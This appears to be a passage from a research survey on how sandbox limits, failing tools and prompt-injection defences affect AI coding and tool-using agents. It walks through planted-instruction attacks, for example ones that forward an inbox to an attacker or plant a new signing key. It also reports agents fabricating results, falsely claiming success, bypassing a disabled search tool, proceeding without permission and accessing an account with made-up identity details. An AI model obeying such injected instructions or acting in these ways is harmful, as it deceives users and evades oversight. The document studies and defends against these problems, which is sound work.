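The working calculator added 27.8 points, less than the 41.9 points lost to the format and procedure for calling it. Of the problems the model solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one, it could also solve 95% without tools. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tool tends to add little when it overlaps with what the model can already do.

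The coding experiment fits that conclusion, because the agents could read, search and edit files through code. But having more tools did not reduce their accuracy by a comparable amount, so the calculator results are a poor guide to the size of the tax for a modern coding agent. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents on engineering work, gives a small example of overlap with newer models. It switched an image-reading tool on and off for 60 modelling tasks in which the agent had already received the drawing. With the tool on, Kimi K3 solved two tasks it had failed without it and failed five it had solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

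### How much specialised tools still add

Specialised tools used to matter more. SWE-agent, a harness from 2024, gave models special commands for viewing and editing code. Yang and colleagues report that these commands raised its success rate on SWE-bench by 10.7 points compared with a plain shell. A later harness from the same project, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and offers only the shell, yet it has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people have checked. The models had improved a lot in between, so one can't tell from that score alone how much specialised tools would still have added.

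Liu and Han (2026) provide a better test in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running the same models in both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code. Across four models and about 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code's success rate was 0.2 points higher on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, where they expected the harness to matter most, the average difference across seven models was 0.4 points. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of those tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

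Which harness did better depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code led by 2.0 points on the larger set, while mini-SWE-agent led by 1.4 to 1.8 points with two smaller Qwen models. The harnesses also differ in their prompts and in how they shorten long conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Still, the results make it unlikely that models like these would lose anywhere near 10.7 points by relying on the shell.

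In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), researchers hid test runners, the programs that run a project's tests, from small coding agents on 30 tasks. One agent solved 19 tasks without the test runners and 17 with them, and another solved 17 either way. This is weak evidence that the agents did not need test runners, because the number of tasks an unchanged agent solved in the same evaluation sometimes varied by several between runs.

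### Taking away the web or the network

An agent that loses its search tool can still search files through the shell, but one that loses network access cannot download a missing package. Removing a tool does little harm if another way of doing the same thing works almost as well, while removing a capability leaves no alternative. In practice the difference is often a matter of degree. In Boundary-Bench, for example, allowed sites had substitutes for nearly everything the tasks needed from blocked sites.

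A developer can also remove a tool and wrongly believe the capability is gone. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers turned off web search in Codex, but the agent could still search the web using a separate apps feature, despite their network restrictions. Agents tried this in 15 of 8,424 runs, and the researchers had to discard five whole blocks of results.

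*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of coding agents with and without web access. It tested eight models on 500 programming tasks, once with ordinary coding tools and once with added tools for searching the web and reading pages. The tasks included working on scientific software, migrating code to new library versions, and building a project from a description. A blocklist kept agents from looking up the original solutions.

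Seven of the eight models scored higher with web access, but the average gain across all eight was only 1.6 points. The average gain was largest on scientific and engineering software, at 3.4 points, where agents may need specialist knowledge, and was 0.6 points on building a project from a description. Scores rose in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and task type and fell in 10.

Some of the losses came from agents misusing search results. In one case, an agent had to repair a project that used an old version of Django, a framework for building websites. The agent assumed the project used a newer version, searched for information about that version, and applied a pattern that broke the project's tests.

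The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of a network restriction. Agents kept the same shell access in both conditions, so withholding the search tools did not cut off the network. The prompts also differed, because the version with web access included instructions on using what the agent found. Prompting can affect scores a lot. GPT-5.4's score in Codex rose from 48.5 to 56.7 when Chen and colleagues replaced its default prompt with one that encouraged searching.

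In *GameLogicBench*, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only network access. They ran five bundles on 23 tasks from real game projects, both with the network open and with everything blocked except the model's own connection. With the network open, four bundles found the original source code online, and all four scored higher than they did with it blocked. The researchers confirmed direct copying in the runs they inspected, so the higher scores partly reflect finding the answer, as in Jain's comparison. With only 23 tasks, one extra success also adds 4.3 points to a score.

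Liu and Han had the same problem in early tests with web access, where 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix. They discarded those runs and blocked the network.

No experiment that changes only network access seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Such an experiment would keep the model, prompts, tools and tasks the same, use tasks whose solutions are not online, and include enough tasks that depend on a download or outside information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a task provides no information about a tool if the agent finishes without using it, and describes one candidate task that ran for 41 turns without a call to the tool under test. If agents finish most of a benchmark's tasks without using the network, the average will make network access look unimportant even if some projects cannot proceed without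 it.

### Tools that fail during a task

A blocked network often leaves the agent with a tool that appears to be available but returns errors. Several benchmarks imitate this by deliberately making tools fail. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates failures that go away after a retry from those that require a different tool and those that leave no way to finish. If a benchmark included only temporary failures, an agent that retries everything would look robust, even though retrying only wastes money when the sandbox is what blocks the call.

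Some agents give up too early instead. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with many interdependent tools, reports that models including GPT-5 often abandoned tasks after a temporary error when they could have retried or used another tool.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested what a coding agent does when it cannot get the data it needs. The researchers ran Qwen Code, an open-source harness, with two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In each of six tasks, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. In one condition the service refused access, so the agent could write a result file only by making up its contents.

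Qwen3-8B made up a result in two of its six runs and Qwen3-32B in three. They averaged 7.7 and 3.8 requests to the service, although repeating a request could not help. The researchers then added a program that detected a failed call and inserted a message before the model's next turn. The message contained the error and an instruction to retry, correct the call, or stop and tell the user. With these messages, both models reported the problem in every run, made only one request and never wrote a result file.

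The messages were less reliable when the service failed only temporarily. Qwen3-32B then passed all six tasks instead of three, but Qwen3-8B passed two instead of three. The test is far too small to show how often coding agents invent results, and larger models may behave differently. But it shows that a success rate can leave out part of the harm, since a made-up result may hurt the user more than a failure the agent reports.

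The researchers also tried the messages on ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools introduced in *When Tools Fail* (2026). On tasks with visible errors, the success rate rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults. For permanent faults, stopping counts as a success, so a higher score there does not mean the agent completed more work. On Loud/Quiet, another benchmark of failing tools, the messages made no measurable difference.

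The program guessed the type of failure from the error text and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A version that knew the exact type of each fault did better still, by 16.8 points for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones. Harnesses that label sandbox denials give the agent similar information. This might also prevent some invented results, but Woo and colleagues did not test real sandbox denials.

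## Experiments that measure protection and task success together

The experiments described so far, including Boundary-Bench, measure how much restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness but not how much protection they give. Other researchers measure both by giving an agent ordinary tasks and hiding malicious instructions in the material it reads. Two prominent defences, CaMeL and Progent, stopped nearly all such attacks on office tasks and reduced task success fairly little or not at all. On less predictable tasks, both prevented the agent from doing most of its work. Two defences built for coding agents in 2026 each stopped about nine in ten attacks and caused the agent to fail few or no additional tasks, although they made it slower.

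### Two rates instead of one

In the usual design, the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without a defence. In some runs, the researchers plant an instruction in a file, web page or email that the agent will read. A bill that the user wants paid might contain an order to send money to a stranger. The researchers then report the task success rate together with a second rate:

*Attack success rate (%) = 100 × attacks that achieve their goal ÷ attacks attempted*

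Experiments need to measure both attack success and task success because an agent that does nothing is safe from every attack. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) used Llama Guard 4, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to check every tool call of a coding agent. Attack success fell from 99.4% to 11.5%, but task success also fell, from 71.5% to 1.2%, because the checker refused most calls. Refusing steps that a task needs is called over-blocking.

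The share of refused actions is a poor substitute for task success, because a single refused step can make a task fail if nothing else will do the job. *LivePI* (2026) reports that seven custom policies reduced attack success to 0% with a block rate of only 0.11% on a separate set of ordinary tasks, but that rate doesn't show how many of those tasks succeeded.

With both rates, a developer can work out when a defence pays for itself:

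*share of tasks that meet an attack × fall in attack success × damage per successful attack > fall in task success × value of a task + overhead per task*

Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and a successful attack does $10,000 of damage. A defence that lowers task success by 5 percentage points costs 50 cents per task on average. If it also lowers attack success by 40 points, it saves an average of $4,000 on each task that is attacked. Leaving overhead aside, the defence is worth having if more than one task in 8,000 is attacked.

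### A policy that stops an attack and a legitimate step

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that allow only the calls the task seems to need.
2. A program compares each call with the rules. If no rule allows the call, the agent receives an error with the reason.
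3. After a call returns, the language model may propose new rules based on what the agent has learned.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new rules permit anything that the old ones did not. If they don't, they take effect at once. If they do, they need approval.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The first rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes rules that allow reading the 20 latest emails and posting to Slack, and the user approves them. One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the call fails. The agent then posts the summary, completing the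 user's task.

Suppose another of the 20 emails is a genuine request from Alice for an emailed copy of the summary, and the user would want her to have it. The same policy also blocks sending it to her.

| Agent's call | Does a rule allow it? | Wanted by the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 20 latest emails | Yes | Yes |
| Post the summary to the user's Slack account | Yes | Yes |
| Email the inbox to eve@evil.com | No | No |
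| Email the summary to Alice (added to the example) | No | Yes |

Both instructions reach the agent in an email, and both need a permission that the policy doesn't grant. A person could approve a rule for Alice's address alone. If nobody is available, a system that denies every extension to the policy leaves the task unfinished, while one that approves every extension may also approve a rule for the attacker.

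Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. Progent cut attack success there from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, 70.3% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 3.9% with it. Task success stayed at about the level of the undefended agent on both, although the paper shows this in charts without exact figures.

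In these tests the system approved every extension, to imitate a user who accepts every prompt out of approval fatigue. Attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the researchers froze the first set of rules instead, and 0% with a careful human reviewer. Only 6% of the proposed updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have had few to check. The paper doesn't report the overhead in time or tokens, but it is unlikely to be negligible, because the procedure adds one model call at the start and up to two after each tool call.

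### Fixing the plan in advance

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a stricter design from Google DeepMind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains how it works. One language model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and these labels, then allows or blocks the call.

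In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The plan is to read the file, extract the amount and account number, and send the money. A planted instruction cannot add a step, because the second model's output only fills in values, but it could still supply a false account number. The policy can refuse that number because it came from an untrusted file. However, the genuine number comes from the same file, so a policy that refuses all such values also stops the payment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) attributes many of CaMeL's failures to such blanket refusals.

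Accounts of CaMeL's results agree on protection but differ on usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Davidovich and colleagues, summarising the same work, say it lowers task success by several points and uses 2.8 times as many tokens. Tallam and Miller put task completion at 67% but don't give the undefended agent's rate, so their figure alone doesn't show how much task success is lost.

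### The same defences on less predictable tasks

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that results like these depend on easy tasks. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in online shopping, GitHub repository management and daily life, which they combine with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way. For instance, a purchase may trigger a request for a one-time password, which the agent has to fetch from the user's inbox. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a website, email or tool, so a defence that removes all outside instructions removes something the agent needs.

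The table shows results for GPT-4o with no defence and with six of the ten defences that they tested.

| Defence | How it works | Task success, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI detector | Screens tool results for planted instructions | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem irrelevant at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
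| Progent | Rules for each tool call, updated during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plan made at the start, which a second model can revise | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Plan fixed at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Progent lowered attack success by 36 points, much as it had on AgentDojo, but it also lowered task success by 47 points. CaMeL stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from completing any tasks.

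Task design explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. A defence that blocked every unforeseen step would therefore lose at most 6.2 points on AgentDojo, but it could lose its entire score on AgentDyn.

Progent can update its rules and still did worse than DRIFT, so the need to change plans cannot fully explain the results. Li and colleagues blame the number of tools and the length of the tasks. An average AgentDyn task offers 33 tools and takes 7.1 steps, compared with 20 tools and 3.5 steps in AgentDojo. They found that Progent's mistakes about which tools to allow built up over a long task until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

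Their results for the three groups of tasks only partly support this. The last column below is Progent's average task success across 12 models divided by the average without a defense.

| Tasks | Tools | Average steps | Share of successes that Progent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 39 | 9.3 | 9% |
| GitHub management | 34 | 6.3 | 41% |
| Daily life | 27 | 6.3 | 28% |

Progent did worst on shopping, which has the most tools and the longest tasks, and this fits the explanation. But it kept more successes on GitHub management than on daily life, even though GitHub management has more tools and its tasks are about the same length.

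Differences in set-up may explain some of the rest. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed harmless read-only tools in every task, so Progent never had to predict whether a task would need them. If Li and colleagues ran Progent without such a list, its absence caused some of the extra loss. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which suits an unattended agent but leaves out the person who would normally help when a step is blocked.

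CaMeL's score of zero is particularly hard to interpret. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. The paper also classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. CaMeL failed even those, because of either interruptions such as password checks or a lack of suitable policies. The score shows that CaMeL does not work on such tasks without further preparation, but a well-prepared version might do better.

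### Stronger models change the calculation

A defence is worth less if the model already resists the attacks. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, and 0.9% of the attacks succeeded. Progent reduced these rates to 16.7% and 0.2%. With the invented values used earlier ($10 per task and $10,000 per successful attack), Progent would pay for itself with GPT-4o if about one task in 770 included an attack. With Sonnet 4.5, about one task in 12 would need to include one.

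The low attack rate partly reflects weak attacks. Li and colleagues used a standard template by default and suspect that newer models have seen it in training. When they wrote attacks to suit each scenario, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose to 3.0%. Attacks through other channels can be far more effective. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) tested the same model in Claude Code with malicious text in skill files, which give an agent instructions for particular kinds of work. The agent attempted the attacker's action in 36.0% of cases while completing 80.0% of its tasks. Developers therefore can't use a model's attack rate on office tasks to judge its risk in a coding harness.

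### A second model that reviews each action

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies rule-breaking by agents that are not under attack. The agents serve simulated airline and shop customers in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. One rule is to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the full version of the system, one model acts as planner, actor and verifier. The planner chooses the next step, the actor writes the tool call, and the verifier checks the call against the rules before it runs. If the verifier rejects the call, the actor receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposed call runs anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs.

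The researchers counted successes separately according to whether the agent had broken a rule on the way:

*task success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate*

Measuring protection and task success together shows whether the agent did the job and followed the rules in the same run, which separate averages for success and violations would hide.

| Model and tasks | Task success without → with review | Safe success without → with review | Tokens compared with no review |
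|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Task success barely changed, but users of such a system would pay for two to three times as many tokens and get very few additional safe successes. The verifier caught 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in the shop tasks, but the agents broke rules constantly, and one missed violation is enough to make a run unsafe. In one run without review, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account.

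Sah and colleagues conclude that agents recover poorly from a rejection, but the small models they tested may simply have been too weak for the tasks. Runs with at least one rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, and runs with neither succeeded only 21.3% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a strong coding agent would recover.

### How far the results carry over to coding

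None of the four studies tests ordinary programming. They tested CaMeL and Progent on office tasks and the verifier on customer service, while AgentDyn's agents shopped, ran errands and managed repositories. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding product, but tested the combination on AgentDojo's office tasks.

Joos and Pradel ran the closest equivalent experiment on coding agents. They tested mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.6 Luna on 85 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and added 340 attacks through the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script or the project's own tests. AgentBouncer, the defense they tested, intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, before they take effect. Preset rules and saved decisions settle nearly all of these requests. A language model judges whether each of the rest, about eight per task, is safe and necessary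 for the task. A denied request fails with a permission error, and the agent then receives a note about the denial.

The defence reduced attack success from 99.4% to 10.6%. Task success was 72.9% with the defence and 71.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost an extra $0.0036, or 38%. Most of the attacks that still worked were partial steps without obvious harm, such as reading a sensitive file but doing nothing with it.

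Cruder rules did worse on the same tasks. One set, from an earlier system called AgentSpec, blocked every command that invoked Python. This lowered attack success to 28.8%, but about a quarter of the agent's legitimate calls failed and task success fell to 63.5%. The agent could still write patches but had to submit most of them untested.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested CapScope, a defence closer to Progent's. A coordinating agent assigns work to a runner that runs the tests, a patcher that edits the code, and a verifier that reruns the tests. CapScope uses the user's request and the project's file names to set the maximum permissions for the task, then gives each agent only part of them.

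In the paper's example, a tampered test prints a message that the project's signing key has changed, with an instruction to put the new one in `src/auth/keys.py`. The new key belongs to the attacker. A policy for the whole task has to allow edits under `src/` because the repair needs them. CapScope denies those edits to the runner, which reads the message, but allows them to the patcher, so the repair can go ahead.

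They compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs each and a planted instruction in every run:

| Permissions | Repairs completed | Attacks that worked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 72 | 47 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of dangerous actions | 70 | 46 | 140 seconds |
| Rules for the task, shared by all agents | 68 | 33 | 194 seconds |
| Separate rules for each agent (CapScope) | 68 | 3 | 316 seconds |

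The fixed list was almost useless because the attacks used ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file. CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents, but only two of its seven failures came from a missing permission. In both, the system had not predicted that the repair would need to write to the source code. Three other runs had fixed the bug but reached the time limit. Much of the delay seems to come from agents repeating refused actions, which a user could have stopped.

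These losses are much smaller than those on AgentDyn, even though a coding agent can't plan a repair in detail before it has read the code. This is possibly because coding policies can grant broad permissions, such as editing one directory and running the tests, without listing the steps in advance. A design like CaMeL's would probably fit less well, since it writes its plan from a trusted request, and a bug report may come from a stranger. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes having one agent read the report and pass a hint to another, which writes the patch without seeing the report.

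In both coding experiments, agents repaired code in projects that were ready to run, so they seldom needed anything beyond the project's own files and tests. Bouras and colleagues expect agents to lack necessary permissions more often during large restructurings and dependency upgrades, where an agent may discover partway through that it needs another package or has to change files nobody anticipated.

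## What transcripts show agents doing when blocked

When a sandbox blocked an operation in the Boundary-Bench transcripts, coding agents mostly kept looking for another way to finish. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or produced work that failed the tests. In experiments with broken tools, models usually admit a failure when the tool returns a clear error. They do so much less reliably when it returns incomplete data without an error, and some claim success when the user presses them for an answer.

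### Seven ways to respond

A blocked agent has roughly seven options and may try several in one run. Most examples in the table come from the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues.

| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A run sends up to 86 more requests to an address that the proxy has already refused | Uses time and achieves nothing while the policy stands |
| Take another permitted route | An agent cannot download a package from the main R site and finds it in an Ubuntu repository | The substitute may differ from the original |
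| Build the missing piece | An agent compiles the tools it lacks from source in the workspace | Slow and expensive |
| Substitute data | An agent cannot reach the usual host of an image collection and gets images elsewhere | The data may not be equivalent |
| Ask for access | An agent in Codex requests permission to run a command outside the sandbox | Takes somebody's attention |
| Stop and report | An agent tells the user that it could not open a protected file | The work remains undone |
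| Claim success without doing the work | An agent submits a dataset's token count, possibly from memory, after the proxy has refused the download | The user trusts a result that has no evidence behind it |

Nobody could grant access in Boundary-Bench, so its transcripts cannot show how well asking would have worked. An agent that asks may also fail to wait for the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies.

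### How the runs ended

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failed runs by when they stopped. They counted a failure as a timeout if the agent used at least 95% of the task's time limit, as an early stop if the run was among the shortest tenth for that task, and as a wrong solution otherwise. The table covers the 82 tasks that remained solvable, with 2,952 runs under each policy.

| Policy | Solved | Timed out | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
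|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open baseline | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest policy | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Under the strictest policy, agents had roughly 130 more timeouts, 80 more wrong solutions and nine more early stops than under the baseline. Timeouts account for about 59% of the additional failures and wrong solutions for 37%.

Removing administrator rights added nearly equal numbers of timeouts and wrong solutions. The remaining limits added only timeouts, perhaps because an agent starts a long search for a replacement when a download is refused. That increase was only 1.9 points, so it could partly be chance.

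The four models in Terminus-2 produced most of the additional timeouts, while the additional failures in Codex were almost all wrong solutions that the agent submitted with time remaining. Longer time limits would therefore probably help the Terminus-2 bundles more than the Codex ones.

These categories are based on running time and test results, not on what the agent told the user. A run counts as a wrong solution if the agent works for half its allotted time and then honestly explains that it could not finish, but also if the agent claims success and the tests fail. The low share of early stops shows that agents rarely quit quickly, but not how many admitted at the end that they had failed.

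### How often agents hit the limits

Davidovich and colleagues also counted blocked actions by checking the sandbox's own records, such as the proxy's log of refusals, and searching the transcripts for typical error messages. They excluded runs with incomplete transcripts, because the missing part might contain a denial. This left 2,051 of the 3,204 runs under the strictest policy, and 675 of them (33%) had at least one blocked action.

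| Limit | Runs with a denial | Denials | Denials per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Filesystem | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Two-thirds of the runs had no recorded denials. Five tasks, including two that the policy made impossible, accounted for 53% of the denials, while 14 of the 88 tasks with usable transcripts had none.

In 62% of the network denials, the agent was retrying a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. The other 38%, about 2,000 denials, were first refusals, which works out to four different destinations per affected run. Agents that hit the network limit therefore usually tried several sources.

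The 62% figure does not measure how often agents chose to retry, because package installers retry on their own. Suppose an agent runs one install command, and the installer contacts a blocked host six times before it gives up. The proxy logs six denials, five of which are re-attempts, although the agent has not chosen to retry. If the agent then runs the command again, the log will show 11 re-attempts for a single decision to retry.

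The counting method probably also exaggerates the contrast between the limits. The proxy logs each request it refuses, but the researchers had to find filesystem denials in the transcripts, and they merged repeated error messages from the same operation. Still, they found no retries after "Read-only file system" or "Operation not permitted" errors, which suggests that agents treat those errors as final more readily than a 403.

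These counts don't establish why runs failed. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, runs without a blocked action passed 66.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for runs with at least one, but hard tasks may cause both more denials and more failures. On the tasks whose original solution still worked, successful runs had more denials on average than failed ones (1.04 against 0.67). The log also shows no denial when an agent foresees a limit and avoids it, even if the detour makes the run fail.

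### What workarounds cost on two tasks

The 100-run samples with GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex show in more detail what agents do after a denial. The median cost rose to 2.9 times the baseline on the compiler task, `compile-compcert`, and to 3.0 times on the classifier task, `caffe-cifar-10`, but the success rate fell only on the classifier task, from 90% to 29%.

The researchers read all 200 transcripts from the restricted runs and attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds. Agents abandoned the blocked route and compiled a set of tools from source or looked for substitute data. The few very cheap runs were the ones where the agent stopped soon after being blocked.

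Both tasks normally need system-wide installation and a source outside the allowlist. For the compiler, the researchers' permitted solution unpacks the programming language OCaml into the workspace, then builds the proof assistant Coq and the compiler from code on GitHub. Their solution for the classifier builds the old Caffe library and its dependencies in the workspace and downloads the training images from GitHub. Both solutions take many steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain why Luna succeeded much more often with the compiler.

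If average costs rose by the same factor as the medians, each successful compiler build cost 2.9 times as much as before, and each successfully trained classifier cost about nine times as much (3.0 × 90 ÷ 29). For a task like the classifier, a developer might well prefer an agent that stops at the first refusal and asks for the download.

Across all 82 solvable tasks, successful runs under the strictest policy took 13% more time, 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens than matching runs under the baseline, so resource use does not usually triple. The researchers picked these two tasks for their contrasting success rates and tested only one bundle on them.

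### A correct result that no other program can use

A workaround can produce the right answer and still leave the task unfinished. In `mcmc-sampling-stan`, the agent has to install RStan, which connects the statistics language R to the modelling program Stan, and use it to estimate a model's parameters. The twelve bundles passed 88.9% of their 36 runs under the open baseline but none under the strictest policy, although nearly all of them got the statistics right.

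The runs typically went as follows:

1. The agent tried to download the package from CRAN. In 31 of the 36 runs, the proxy answered a request to CRAN's main mirrors with a 403.
2. The agent tried other mirrors until it found that an allowed operating-system repository carried the package.
3. It put the package in a directory of its own and told its script to look there.
4. The script ran and estimated the parameters. The verifier's checks of these estimates passed in all but two runs.
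5. The verifier opened a new R session and looked for RStan. The new session did not know about the agent's directory, so this check failed in every run.

The researchers' solution avoids the problem with a small wrapper program that points any R session to the package. They also corrected the verifier to check the workspace for such a wrapper, but all 36 runs still failed because no agent had made its installation available to other programs.

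The same kind of correction worked much better on `sqlite-with-gcov`, which requires a special build of the database program SQLite. The success rate rose from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% under the baseline. The task's instructions specify the build directory, so the agents and the corrected verifier both used it. Developers could probably prevent some of these failures by telling the agent where to install things and who else needs to use them.

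Almost all of the `mcmc-sampling-stan` runs would have been useful to someone who needed only the estimates. But a colleague who later opened R on the same machine would have found RStan missing.

### Whether agents admit that a tool failed

A blocked agent can still help the user by reporting the problem accurately. Developers and researchers test this by giving a model a broken or missing tool and checking its final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) discusses checks for deceptive behaviour, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats them on conversations that resemble ordinary use. Several papers from autumn 2026 examine tool failures in more detail.

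Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases, web requests and a shell. They made tools fail in nine ways, for a total of 2,100 runs, and compared each final answer with the correct one. The table shows four of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Failure admitted, or no result given |
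|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Agents that hit permission errors rarely gave a false answer, but they seldom found a way to finish the task. Incomplete data was more dangerous. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct figure was $48,750.

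Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in different ways to check that the returned content caused the difference. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a refusal. Across all faulty runs, DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 5.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. The other two models were versions of Llama 3.1, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest coding agents of late 2026.

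In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast when they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the model for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, but withheld the values. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers under the researchers' standard prompt. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

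That percentage overstates how often the model made up a value. Sethi and colleagues also counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented the unusable content as the value or gave a false reason for not answering. A user would notice a balance of "[REDACTED]" far more easily than a plausible made-up number.

Both experiments suggest that a sandbox should make its denials obvious. An agent that gets a 403 or a permission error can tell that something went wrong. But if a command prints an empty list because the sandbox has hidden the records, as in Apache Magpie's virtual machine example, the agent may wrongly report that nothing is running, even if it is trying to be accurate.

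Even when an error is clear, models sometimes claim success if the user presses for a particular kind of answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models a request and a visible tool failure, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment, and had people judge the replies. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies.

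Most of these claims came when the user insisted on a choice between set answers or asked the model to conceal the failure. For Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3, the rate was 85.0% in the first case, also high in the second, and close to zero for neutral or urgent requests. A program that accepts only "pass" or "fail" from an agent may create the same pressure as a user who insists on set answers, so it should also allow "could not run".

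### Instructions that make reports more honest

Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce false claims of success. Telling the model to be open about failures reduced them from 22.8% to 9.3%, and requiring it to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced them to 0.8%. The four fields also raised the share of useful replies from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models weren't simply refusing to help. Because the test included no working tools, we can't tell from it whether the format makes models too cautious about genuine successes.

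Sethi and colleagues added a single sentence that made the model declare whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87% across all types of failure. Kaynar and colleagues tried an instruction never to invent values, which was less effective. It reduced false answers after permission errors from about 15% to 6%, but the rate after incomplete data stayed near 40%.

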